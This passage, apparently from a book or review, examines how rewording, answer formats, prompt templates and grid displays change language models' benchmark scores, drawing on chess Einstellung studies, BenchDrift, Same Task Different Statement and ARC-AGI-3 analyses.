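Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed in 2008 that years of experience can have the same effect as Luchins's practice problems. They asked strong chess players to find the shortest win for White in a position with two solutions. One was a five-move smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which a knight checkmates a king trapped by its own pieces. The other was less familiar and took three moves. Many players found the smothered mate and missed the shorter win. When the researchers changed the position slightly so that the smothered mate no longer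 worked, players of similar strength found the three-move solution.

This control shows that the players could find the better solution and that the familiar one hindered them. Bilalić and colleagues also recorded eye movements. Players who had found the smothered mate said they were looking for something better, but they kept looking at its squares. Having a familiar solution available reduced players' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, though more skilled players were less susceptible.

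### Altered problems and the familiar answer

Language models sometimes appear to solve the familiar version of a well-known problem when they are given an altered one. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024), Wu, Qiu and colleagues asked models to add numbers in base 9, where place values are powers of nine instead of ten. In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100, but a solver who adds in the usual way gets 89, which isn't a valid base-9 number. GPT-4 and other models of the time did much worse in base 9 than in base 10, although they still got some sums right.

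Only some of these failures occur because the model solved the familiar problem instead. Duchnowski and colleagues counted how many of GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted problems would have been optimal under the textbook rules. The share was 10% with a worked example and 16% with code.

These figures probably miss some cases, because a model that mistakes an inverted problem for the textbook one can also get the textbook one wrong, and such an answer would not be counted. With a worked example, GPT-4o solved about half of the actual textbook problems, so at a rough estimate, perhaps 20% of its errors came from attempting the wrong problem. That would still leave most of the errors unexplained.

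The comparison with chess is only an analogy so far. The smothered mate was a correct way to win, just not the fastest, while the textbook answer to an inverted problem is usually wrong. Bilalić and colleagues also showed that players found the faster solution when the familiar one was no longer available. The studies of altered problems have no equivalent control, so a model may fail simply because it can't solve the new version. Attention weights also differ from eye movements, because a model can attend to many tokens at once and a large weight doesn't prove that a token affected the answer.

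Luchins's experiment would be easier to repeat with a model than the chess one, because a tester can put the practice problems in the prompt. The tester would give the model the jars of 23, 49 and 3 units, with and without the practice problems, and ask for the fewest steps each time. If the model found 23 − 3 only without the practice, the familiar method would have blocked the better one, at least on that problem. Repeating this many times with new numbers would test the Einstellung effect directly instead of relying on an analogy.

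DeepSeek-R1's failures on inverted colouring problems do not look much like a mental set. Its score fell from 100% to 38%, but it often noted in its reasoning that the problem was not the standard version, and it apparently looked for another way to solve it. When its direct attempts failed, it was usually because it ran out of tokens.

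## Benchmark questions reworded and recast

Some of the altered problems in the previous section took more work than the originals, which makes lower scores on them hard to interpret. A tester can also change a question in ways that should not matter to a solver who understands it. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation after a label, and LLaMA-2-13B's scores differed by up to 76 percentage points. Most differences were far smaller, with a median of 7.5 points between the best and worst of ten layouts.

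One 2026 study rewords each question about 20 times to see how often a model's answer changes, and another from the same year rewrites problems in ways that might make them easier. Both report very large effects, but much of each effect comes from giving the model many attempts.

### Best, worst and reported accuracy

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchDrift, a tool that automatically rewords benchmark questions. The study used 500 questions from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MATH-Hard (more difficult maths). One language model wrote the rewordings and a second discarded any that changed the correct answer, leaving an average of 20.2 rewordings per question. Eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters answered every version once, and a separate language model marked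 their answers.

In one GSM8K problem, four books stand on a shelf. The first is 31 mm thick and the second is 50 mm. The third is 5 mm thinner than the second, and the fourth is twice as thick as the first, so their total thickness is 31 + 50 + 45 + 62 = 188 mm. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved the original problem. It also solved a very polite version, one that called the second book "the next book", and one that described the shelf as an art display. When the problem became a series of smaller questions, Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information.

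Thakur and colleagues compare three figures:

- Reported accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right in the original wording.
- Worst-case accuracy is the share it gets right in the original wording and in every rewording.
- Best-case accuracy is the share it gets right in at least one wording.

Phi-4's reported accuracy on GSM8K was 93.4%. Its accuracy was 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best case. Across all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the gap between best and worst averaged 74.7 percentage points.

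This gap is the share of questions that a model got right in some wordings and wrong in others. It does not mean that rewording a benchmark would move its score by 75 points. Thakur and colleagues estimate that a tester who reworded each question only once would see the result change on about 20% of them. Some of those changes would be gains and others losses, so the overall score would change by less.

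### The effect of many attempts

A model can have a low worst-case score without being especially sensitive to wording. Suppose it makes a random mistake on 7% of its answers, however the question is phrased. Its chance of correctly answering the original question and all 20 rewordings is 0.93^21, or about 22%, which is lower than Phi-4's worst-case score of 38.2%.

The prediction depends heavily on the number of versions. Thakur and colleagues report an average of 20.2 rewordings in one place and roughly 13 in another. GSM8K questions also had fewer rewordings than MMLU questions. With 13 rewordings, random slips would give a worst-case score of 0.93^14, or about 36%, which is very close to Phi-4's score.

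Questions also differ in difficulty. Let p_i be the chance that a model solves question i in a randomly chosen wording, and suppose that its answers to different wordings of the same question are otherwise independent. With k wordings, the expected worst-case accuracy is the average of p_i^k, and the expected best-case accuracy is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. Three imaginary models with the same average accuracy of 93% would then get very different results from 21 wordings:

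| How the errors are spread | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Every question has a 93% chance of success | 22% | 100% |
| Half are always right, and the rest have an 86% chance | 52% | 100% |
| 93% are always right, and the rest are always wrong | 93% | 93% |

Adding wordings can only lower the worst-case score and raise the best-case score, so neither score is comparable between tests that use different numbers of wordings. The best-case score is especially easy to inflate on multiple-choice questions. A model that guessed independently at random among four options on each of 21 versions of a question would be right at least once 99.8% of the time. The best-case scores of 90% to 97% on MMLU are therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

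Thakur and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, so that the same prompt should produce the same answer each time. This rules out ordinary sampling noise, but when a model can only just solve a question, any small change to the prompt may still flip its answer between right and wrong, much as a new random draw would. *FormInv* (2026), a study of reworded maths problems, samples several answers to each wording to separate these slips from consistent failures.

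Thakur and colleagues have evidence that particular wordings matter. Adding whitespace turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, while splitting the problem into smaller questions did so for 48.9%. The 32 kinds of rewording also ranked similarly by damage across the eight models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77, which would not happen if the errors were random.

### Do strong models lose more?

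Thakur and colleagues conclude that rewording gives weak models a net gain, while strong models lose far more than they gain. The net loss rises almost linearly with reported accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98.

Arithmetic accounts for much of this pattern. A model that scores 95% can lose up to 95 points but gain at most 5, while a model that scores 10% can lose at most 10 but gain up to 90. Losses are reported accuracy minus worst-case accuracy, and gains are best-case accuracy minus reported accuracy, so losses minus gains equal twice the reported accuracy minus the sum of the worst-case and best-case accuracies. Given many attempts at each question, a model that slipped at random would get nearly every question right at least once and wrong at least once. Losses minus gains would then rise steeply with reported accuracy even if no wording was harder than another.

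Dividing losses by the number of answers that were right, and gains by the number that were wrong, removes these limits. On GSM8K this gives:

| Model | Worst / reported / best | Correct answers lost in some rewording | Wrong answers recovered in some rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0 / 94.8 / 99.0 | 60% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2 / 93.4 / 99.2 | 59% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 / 87.6 / 98.2 | 68% | 85% |
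| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.2 / 86.2 / 98.2 | 82% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8 / 82.6 / 97.4 | 77% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8 / 48.4 / 91.2 | 94% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 / 48.0 / 88.8 | 91% | 78% |
| Granite-34B-Code | 1.4 / 48.0 / 88.6 | 97% | 78% |

Stronger models are more stable on this measure. The two highest-scoring models lost about 60% of their correct answers in at least one rewording, while the three weakest lost more than 90%. Strong models lose more points in total, but only because they start with more correct answers.

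### Faulty rewordings

These figures are meaningful only if the rewordings are equivalent to the originals, and the one Phi-4 failed may not be. It asks, "How much less thick is the third book than the second book?", but the original *states* that the difference is 5 mm. The published example is abridged, so the missing part may give the measurements. If it doesn't, Phi-4 was right that it lacked information. Other rewordings of this kind may have the same defect, which could help explain why every model scored so much lower on them.

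No person checked the model that screened the rewordings or the one that marked the answers, and Thakur and colleagues name this as the most important open question about their exact numbers. They repeated the analysis with other models in these roles. The ranking of the tested models by fragility hardly changed, but the average loss fell from 45.9 points to between 34.0 and 36.2, and the gap between best and worst case fell from 74.7 points to between 60 and 62. They describe these shifts as within the margins of error, but those margins are at most 4.4 points, which is smaller than any of these shifts.

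Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, screened their rewordings more carefully. They discarded a rewording if one language model judged that it asked for different information, or if a second model did not find that it and the original implied each other. People then checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the screening on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. The study covers 13 models and four benchmarks, and average accuracy usually changed by no more than about 5 points.

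On GSM8K, all 13 models scored lower on average across the rewordings than on the original wording, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 94.0% to 89.7%. When Faghih and colleagues used its most common result for each question, it scored 93.6%, so most of its extra errors were spread over questions it usually got right. A few faulty rewordings could cause this, since even this screening let some through. The models may also have seen the original GSM8K questions in training, which would favor the original wording.

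The two studies overlap on three models, and one result looks wrong. On the original GSM8K questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.6% in Thakur and colleagues' test and 84.9% in Faghih and colleagues', and Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.6% and 91.0%. But Qwen3-8B scored 48.0% in the first study and 93.2% in the second. A 45-point difference on the same benchmark must come mainly from how the researchers ran or marked the test. The model may have run out of tokens before it finished reasoning. Whatever the cause, Qwen3-8B's BenchDrift results are poor evidence about wording. They include the paper's worked example, in which the model gets the price of four apples and two oranges wrong after receiving the full formula.

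### Rewriting problems to help

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, start from the idea behind the monster-and-globe experiments, that restating a problem can make it much easier for people. They allow a rewrite only if it follows four rules:

- It keeps every fact, quantity and relation that the solver needs.
- It keeps the same goal and constraints.
- It keeps the same correct answers and the same answer format.
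- The writer works from the problem alone, and adds neither the answer nor any intermediate result that takes solving to find.

They use three families of rewrite. For the bookshelf problem, these might look as follows:

| Family | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Adds intermediate goals without their answers | The original text, then "Find the thickness of the third book, then the fourth, then add all four" |
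| Typed reformulation | Presents the task as another kind of problem | "What is the shortest shelf that will hold these four books side by side?" |
| Concept reduction | Removes the story and shows the relations | "a = 31, b = 50, c = b − 5, d = 2a. Find a + b + c + d" |

Typed reformulation comes closest to suggesting a new organising principle. Decomposition gives the solver part of a plan. The rules allow this as long as the steps remain unsolved.

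A language model wrote the rewrites, and another round of automatic and human checks removed those that broke the rules. Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,064 problems in maths, logic and programming. Every condition used the same instruction to reason step by step. All eight models received the same rewrites, so at least seven of them worked from text that a different model had written. Some of a weak model's improvement may therefore come from the rewriting model's understanding of the problem.

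In one case where reformulation helped, a programming task asked for a function that adds a tuple to a list. GPT-4o-mini wrote code that changed the list in place, which failed the test. A typed reformulation asked what the list should look like afterwards, and the model then returned a new list and passed. The reformulation may have only clarified an ambiguous instruction by showing what the test would check, without making the programming any easier.

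GPT-4o-mini changed a correct answer to a wrong one after a rewrite from the same family. The original question asked how a typical person would judge the cause of an event at work. The rewrite turned it into something like a policy evaluation and added details to the scenario. This rewrite looks illegal under Zhang and colleagues' own rules, because predicting a typical person's judgement and evaluating a policy are different goals. Two people who checked 240 of the approved rewrites agreed 95% of the time about which were legal, but their agreement doesn't guarantee that every rewrite kept the task the same.

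### Choosing the best version afterwards

The eight models solved an average of 56.0% of the original problems. When Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the model got *any* version right, the average rose to 83.6%. This is again best-case accuracy, with the representation chosen in hindsight, so nobody could achieve it in practice without already knowing the answers. Each extra version also gives the model another attempt.

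Zhang and colleagues ran controls for the extra attempts on GPT-4o-mini:

| What counts as success | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The original, one attempt | 43.7% |
| Any of three attempts at the original | 50.3% |
| Any of six attempts at the original | 54.8% |
| The original or any of five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| The original or any rewrite in a fixed set | 76.0% |

The rewrites raised the score by 32 points, but the paraphrases alone raised it by almost 17, so about half of the increase didn't require a special kind of rewrite. The rest is better evidence that these rewrites have an effect beyond that of ordinary rewording.

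Even so, the rewrites may not have made the problems easier. Some of the logic problems ask only whether an argument is valid or invalid. If a model answers "valid" to one version and "invalid" to another, one of them has to be right. A rewrite that changes the model's answer more often than a paraphrase does will therefore do better in this comparison, even if it only makes the model's guesses more varied.

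Decomposition allows a cleaner comparison because each problem had only one such rewrite, so none could be selected after seeing the results. The models averaged 60.5% on the decomposed problems, 4.5 points more than on the originals. GPT-4o-mini gained 19.3 points, from 43.7% to 63.0%, while GPT-5-mini gained 1.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 2.7. The average gain from a single rewrite is therefore much smaller than the gain from picking the best rewrite afterwards, and it is close to zero for the strongest models.

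GPT-4o-mini was also an unfortunate choice for the controls. It solved 58.5% of a second set of 1,064 original problems, which Zhang and colleagues drew from the same benchmarks by the same method. That is 15 points more than on the first set, while no other model gained more than about 7. Something other than the problems' difficulty may have lowered its first score, and a rewrite that happened to remove this obstacle would look unusually effective.

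Decomposition resembles the most damaging kind of rewording in BenchDrift, since both split a problem into smaller questions. The likely difference is that Zhang and colleagues add the smaller questions to the original text, whereas the BenchDrift example appears to replace stated facts with questions. This difference matters more to a tester than the name of the technique, because breaking a problem into parts can help or do serious damage depending on whether the solver still has all the facts.

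### A rule fixed in advance

The benefit of rewriting a problem no longer depends on knowing the answer if someone can predict which rewrite will help. Zhang and colleagues looked for patterns in the first set of problems. On problems that ask the solver to choose a category, decomposition raised scores by 16.7 points and typed reformulation lowered them by 23.6. Concept reduction worked best on questions about explanations and causes, with gains of 33.7 and 23.2 points respectively. These gains are overstated, because each problem had three concept-reduction rewrites and only the best one counted. The drop from typed reformulation is more convincing, because choosing the best of several versions could only have made it look smaller.

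Before testing the second set, Zhang and colleagues turned these patterns into a fixed rule. GPT-4o used the table of patterns to decide whether to rewrite each problem. A filter then checked each rewrite, and the original was kept if there was doubt. This procedure changed 18.7% of the problems and raised average accuracy on them by 11.0 points. Average accuracy over the whole set rose from 61.7% to 63.8%.

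In a condition called blind rewriting, GPT-4o chose without the table and rewrote a similar share of the problems, and accuracy on those problems fell by 5.6 points. This comparison somewhat overstates the rule's benefit, because Zhang and colleagues mention no filter for the blind condition. Random choices with the same filter as the rule gained 0.8 points, so the learned patterns probably account for about 10 of the rule's 11 points. The two Llama models account for much of the average gain, with gains of 31.2 and 17.1 points. The other six models gained between 2.0 and 9.5.

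The scores for the whole set are less reliable in the comparison conditions. With blind rewriting, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.0 point on the one-fifth of problems that changed, yet its total score fell by 6.7 points, so its results on the unchanged problems must also have worsened. The figures for the fixed rule are consistent with each other, but differences of a few points between whole-set scores call for caution.

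The fixed rule provides the study's strongest evidence because it selects representations without using the answers. Its results show that some representations suit some problems better, and that this is partly predictable. The rule gained about 2 points over the whole set, while choosing in hindsight had added 27.6 on the first set. Much of the difference may come from lucky attempts that no rule could predict, although a better rule might gain more. Both sets came from the same eight benchmarks, so the patterns might not hold elsewhere.

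### Changing the answer options

Changing a question's answer format can change the task, even if the question's wording stays the same. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned each MMLU question into two true-or-false judgements, one about the right answer and one about a wrong answer, and required a model to get both right. Random guessing scores 25% in either format, because picking one of four options and guessing two true-or-false judgements (½ × ½) have the same chance of success. Yet GPT-4o's score fell from 84.7% to 59.5%.

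Zhao and colleagues treat this as a failure to generalise, but the two formats need different knowledge. Suppose a student thinks there is a 40% chance that Canberra is the capital of Australia and a 20% chance for each of three other cities. She will correctly choose Canberra from a list of the four. But if someone asks her only whether Canberra is the capital, the same beliefs should lead her to the wrong answer, "false", because she thinks there is a 60% chance that it isn't.

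Zhao and colleagues got stronger evidence from a second change, in which they lengthened one answer option with details meant not to reveal whether it was correct, such as describing Paris as a city known for its art and food. The accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5 1.5B rose from 60.3% to 89.0% when they lengthened the right option and fell to 36.3% when they lengthened a wrong one, so the model was evidently choosing long answers. GPT-4o's accuracy changed much less, rising from 85.2% to 89.7% in the first case and falling to 83.3% in the second. None of the models in this study reasoned before answering, so the effect may be smaller for models that do.

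### Does robustness come with competence?

The difference between Qwen2.5 1.5B and GPT-4o fits the more optimistic view of Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) that a model becomes robust on a task as it becomes good at it, so robustness needs less separate attention. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, they tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, under 24 conditions, and measured how often a model gave the same answer in all 24. A model's accuracy on a dataset explained 92.4% of the variation in this consistency.

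On IMDB, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer in all conditions for 81% to 94% of the reviews. If their errors had been independent across conditions, that share would have been only 33% to 54%. So the errors were concentrated on a few difficult reviews, as in the last row of the table of imaginary models, and the models were stable on the rest.

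These changes were much milder than BenchDrift's. The 24 conditions combined two versions of the instructions, two numbers of worked examples, three random noise settings (one with no noise) and two sampling temperatures. Apart from the noise, the wording of the film reviews stayed the same. A tester can therefore infer little from the result about what would happen if the questions themselves changed.

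The correlation is also high in large part because datasets differ in difficulty, and an easy dataset produces both high accuracy and high consistency. Models with nearly equal accuracy could still differ in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

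BenchDrift's results fit Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' main claim, that robustness grows with competence, better than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B kept a larger share of their correct answers than the weak models did. Correct answers given with high confidence were also more stable. Rewording made 18.5% of them wrong, compared with 38.1% of those given with low confidence. But 18.5% is still a substantial loss, and a score above 90% did not protect models against the harsher rewordings, at least if those rewordings were valid.

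### Prompt templates and rankings

A benchmark may still rank models correctly if rewording affects them all in the same way. Pan, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Re-Evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation* (2025), using eight programming tasks and ten open models. They made 100 versions of each task's prompt template, the fixed text into which a benchmark inserts each question. The changes were small, such as a different separator or "Initiate your test method with" in place of "Your test method should begin with".

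They measured agreement between the 100 rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models rank identically under every template and 0 if the rankings show no agreement. W was between 0.83 and 0.94 on seven of the tasks, so most rankings there changed little between templates. On the eighth task, deciding whether a piece of code contains a defect, W was only 0.30.

That low figure probably has more to do with the task than with the templates. Defect detection has two possible answers, and the accuracies Pan and colleagues give as examples range from 42% to 58%, which is close to chance. When none of the models can do a task, their order depends on chance, and almost any change will reshuffle them. The disagreements within model families are more informative. The three CodeLlama models differ mainly in size, so one would expect the larger ones to score higher, but on one of the test-writing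 tasks the agreement on their ranking was 0.61, compared with 0.91 for all ten models. Rankings are least stable when models have similar scores, which is also when people most need a benchmark to separate them.

Pan and colleagues found no clear link between a model's capability and its sensitivity to templates, which seems to contradict Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. However, their measure can't show whether capability and sensitivity are linked. It is the score with the original template minus the average over all 100 templates, divided by the standard deviation. This shows whether the original template was unusually good or bad for a model, but a model whose scores vary by 1 point can get the same value as one whose scores vary by 30. Pan and colleagues call a difference of more than one standard deviation substantial and find it in 24% of cases. If scores were normally distributed, a template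 picked at random would exceed that threshold about 32% of the time.

For each pair of models, they also compared each model's ten highest-scoring templates, dividing the number of shared templates by the number of different templates across the two lists. The average was between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the task, while two lists drawn at random would give about 0.05. A template that suits one model is therefore only a little more likely than any other to suit another model. Sclar and colleagues found the same for layouts, and changing the layout sometimes reversed their rankings too. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, the other led by at least 2 points in another layout about 14% of the time.

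In BenchDrift, by contrast, mostly the same rewordings lowered scores across models. The size of the change may explain the difference. Turning a story into a list of questions makes a problem harder, or even impossible, for any model, whereas the effect of a new separator depends on the details of each model's training. If so, using a single fixed template is a bigger threat to fair comparisons than it looks, because any separator favors some models over others.

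Evidence is mixed on whether larger rewordings change how models rank. Faghih and colleagues cite work by Lunardi and colleagues in which paraphrasing benchmark questions lowered scores considerably but mostly preserved the rankings. But in *FormInv*, GPT-4o tied for first among nine models on one kind of paraphrase and came seventh on another. The most extreme reversals involve sets of only 24 and 26 problems, so the exact positions mean little when a single problem is worth about 4 points.

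Marking can also create or hide these effects. According to *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies arose because rigid marking rules rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across prompts was 28 points with such rules and half a point when a language model did the marking. But a language model that marks answers also works from a prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded only the marker's instructions and compared the resulting rankings of four models. On a reading-comprehension task, the models' positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. Testers who reword the questions therefore also need to check whether rewording the marking instructions changes their ranking.

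## ARC-AGI puzzles: how the grid is shown and what the model may keep

ARC-AGI puzzles contain no words, but a tester still has to decide how to show them to a model. The tester can present the same coloured grid as digits, a picture or a list of objects. In the newest version, the model plays a game over many turns, and the tester also decides what information it may keep from one turn to the next.

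The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, now runs the tests.

### Static puzzles and games

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 usually shows three to five pairs of coloured grids. Each pair has an input and the output that a hidden rule makes from it, such as "keep the largest shape and delete the rest". The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The grids have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. A solver gets two attempts, and one wrong cell makes an answer wrong (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*).

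ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format but made the rules longer and more dependent on context. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second. By early 2026, the best system in Vahdati and colleagues' survey solved more than 96% of the puzzles in the first version and 84.6% of those in the second.

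ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of games instead. The player sees a screen of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, she can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells her what the keys do or how to win, so she has to find out by trying. Each game has several levels, and in the later ones she has to combine what she learned in the earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

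The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the model earns (h/a)² of the credit. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who finished the level. Suppose it is 20 actions:

| Actions the model takes | Credit for the level |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 60 | 11% |
| 100 | 4% |

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human median number of actions, so a solution that needs more than that earns nothing. A model that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, but no more than 100% on a whole game. Only actions in the game count, and there is no limit on how long the model can think before each one.

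Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with five levels, they count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that finishes all five at twice the baseline scores 25%. A low score can therefore come from a model that never understood the game or from one that understood it slowly.

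ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. The average human tester scored only 48% on the public games, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When the benchmark launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games.

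### Digits and pictures

Developers usually give models the static puzzles as text. Each grid becomes a list of rows and each colour a digit, so part of a row might read `0,4,4,0`. Two cells that touch vertically can be dozens of tokens apart, much like neighbouring squares in a FEN string. A person sees the coloured grid, where symmetrical shapes and unbroken lines are obvious.

Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, compared the two forms on 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. They split the task into two steps. The model first described the rule in words from the examples, then applied that rule to the new input, and the researchers could use digits or pictures for either step. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved:

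| How the model saw the grids | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, in a single step | 8.25 | 35.0 | 42.25 |
| Digits for both steps | 10.5 | 35.25 | 42.5 |
| Pictures for both steps | 6.25 | 23.75 | 25.0 |
| Pictures to find the rule, digits to apply it | 13.5 | 38.75 | 45.5 |
| The same, then a check with pictures | 14.5 | 42.25 | 46.75 |

Models did much worse with pictures than with digits when they used one form throughout, but they did better with the combination than with either alone. The pictures seem to have changed what kind of rule the models looked for. On one puzzle, GPT-4o concluded from the digits that it should select the number with the highest count, but correctly concluded from the pictures that it should keep the large connected blocks of colour.

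Applying the rule requires precision, and the models often misread individual cells in a picture, for example by confusing one with its neighbour. They also write their answers as text, so a model that sees only pictures has to turn colours back into digits. Even if it got each cell right 99.9% of the time, it would get an entire 20 × 20 grid right only 67% of the time.

When o4-mini applies rules with pictures, it solves 82 fewer of the 400 puzzles, a loss too large to be chance. The gain from finding rules with pictures is only 12 puzzles. All three models show a similar gain, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, Zhang and colleagues also list two scores for o4-mini working from text alone on the same puzzles, 42.25% and 40.5%, so a difference of 7 puzzles can evidently arise without any change in the display.

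For the last row of the table, software drew the model's answer as a picture. The model checked the picture against the examples and could try again, up to three times. To control for the extra attempts, the researchers ran the same procedure with digits only. Compared with the one-step method, o4-mini gained 1 point when it checked digits and 2.5 when it checked pictures. GPT-4o gained 0.5 and 3.75. This control makes the result more convincing than the comparisons of reworded questions that gave a model several attempts without a similar control, although the gain for o4-mini is small. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read pictures more accurately.

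A model that receives only digits may still reason in terms of colours. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC-AGI or any colours. The model's reasoning nonetheless matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as the benchmark does. ARC Prize treats this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC-AGI material. It also means the digits were a familiar notation for this model, as ordinary FEN strings are for others. A tester could measure how much this familiarity helps by changing which digit stands for which colour, since that leaves the puzzle itself unchanged.

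### Lists of objects

In the games, a poor display can make a model use more actions as well as reduce its accuracy. In the November 2026 preprint *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait, an independent researcher, argues that perception, not planning, is the main obstacle in ARC-AGI-3. Banwait's system, Sarbloh, finds the objects in each frame and describes them to a language model.

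Banwait compared nine ways of presenting the opening frames of two games. A rubric listed seven things a player needs to know about each frame, including which object she controls, what the goal is and how to win. Each item was worth up to 2 points, for a maximum of 28. Five of the presentations show what made the difference:

| Presentation | What it contains | Score out of 28 | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
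| Original text version | Every cell as a symbol, with lists of colours and objects | 3 | 3,500 |
| Blueprint | The scene redrawn as a clean map | 8 | 100 |
| Visual routines | Computed facts, such as which objects the player can reach and in how many steps | 15 | 240 |
| Role ledger | Guesses about what each object is for, with a way to test each guess | 20 | 380 |
| Fused briefing | The map, computed facts and guesses together | 25 | 370 |

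The rise from 3 to 25 is not due to the display alone. The blueprint comes closest to showing the same information in another form, and it scored 8. The best version names the probable player, the goal and the move counter, which answers questions in the rubric. In one game it also shows that a shape on the edge of the screen, when rotated and shrunk, matches the shape at the goal. Knowing this gives a player most of the winning plan, as knowing the magic square does in number scrabble.

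The rubric may not measure a model's understanding. Banwait criticises the original version because it "named no agent, no goal and no gauge", which suggests that the points went to the presentation itself. The grader also knew which presentation was which. The program's guesses were much less reliable on 23 other games, where it correctly identified the player in 6 of 14 keyboard games and the move counter in 10 of 20 games. Banwait therefore has Sarbloh mark its guesses as guesses and suggest an action to test each one.

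In a more direct comparison, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of ls20, a maze game, with four kinds of help:

| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| Raw numbers | 200–300, without reaching the goal |
| A picture | 12–24 |
| A picture and a description of its structure | 12 |
| The same, and the ability to run Python code | 6 |

The human baseline is about 10 actions. Under the official scoring, 12 actions would earn 69% of the credit and 24 would earn 17%, while the run with raw numbers would have been stopped after about 50 actions with no credit. If the gap is real, the display determines whether the model appears nearly as good as people or unable to play. But Banwait ran each condition only once, on one level with one model, and a range such as 200–300 is an odd result for a single trial.

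The longer runs give weaker support for the claim about perception. Sarbloh played the 25 public games once without its descriptions and once with them. With the descriptions, its average score rose from 59.4% to 63.5%, but the number of levels it finished fell from 143 to 138 out of 183. The runs also differed in other ways, and Banwait calls the comparison only suggestive. Without the descriptions, the model still had an ordinary picture and a grid of letters, and it finished most of the levels. This suggests that a plain picture with text may be enough for much of the game.

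Banwait attributes 72% of the points lost in the first run to mistaken perception, but that figure is just the share lost on levels the model never finished. On those levels the model typically changed its guess about the goal eight times. But a player can see every object correctly and still fail to work out the goal, because testing theories and dropping the ones that fail is a different skill from reading the grid.

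ARC Prize reached the opposite conclusion about the display. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built by hand. ARC Prize infers that neither the model's perception of the frames nor the text format limits models' performance. The result shows that a model can win a game it receives in this format, but it doesn't rule out that the format lowers scores, because a harness can include code or instructions for picking out the objects, which also changes the display.

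One of Banwait's failed designs also suggests that the display matters. To save tokens, he tried sending the model only the cells that had changed since the last frame. In some games, an action changes something far away, such as an icon on the other side of the screen. Models that received only the changes tended to miss the connection and treat the action as having no effect, so they repeated useless moves.

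Sarbloh's results seem to have depended on memory at least as much as on the display. In the official competition, where it had to play hidden games offline, its score rose from 6.06 to 10.98 when Banwait gave the model a lasting record of its goals, plans, hypotheses and findings. The score rose again, to 16.53, in a version that added the object descriptions but also changed the memory.

### Mistaken theories of the game

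A player of these games also has to work out what kind of game it is. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

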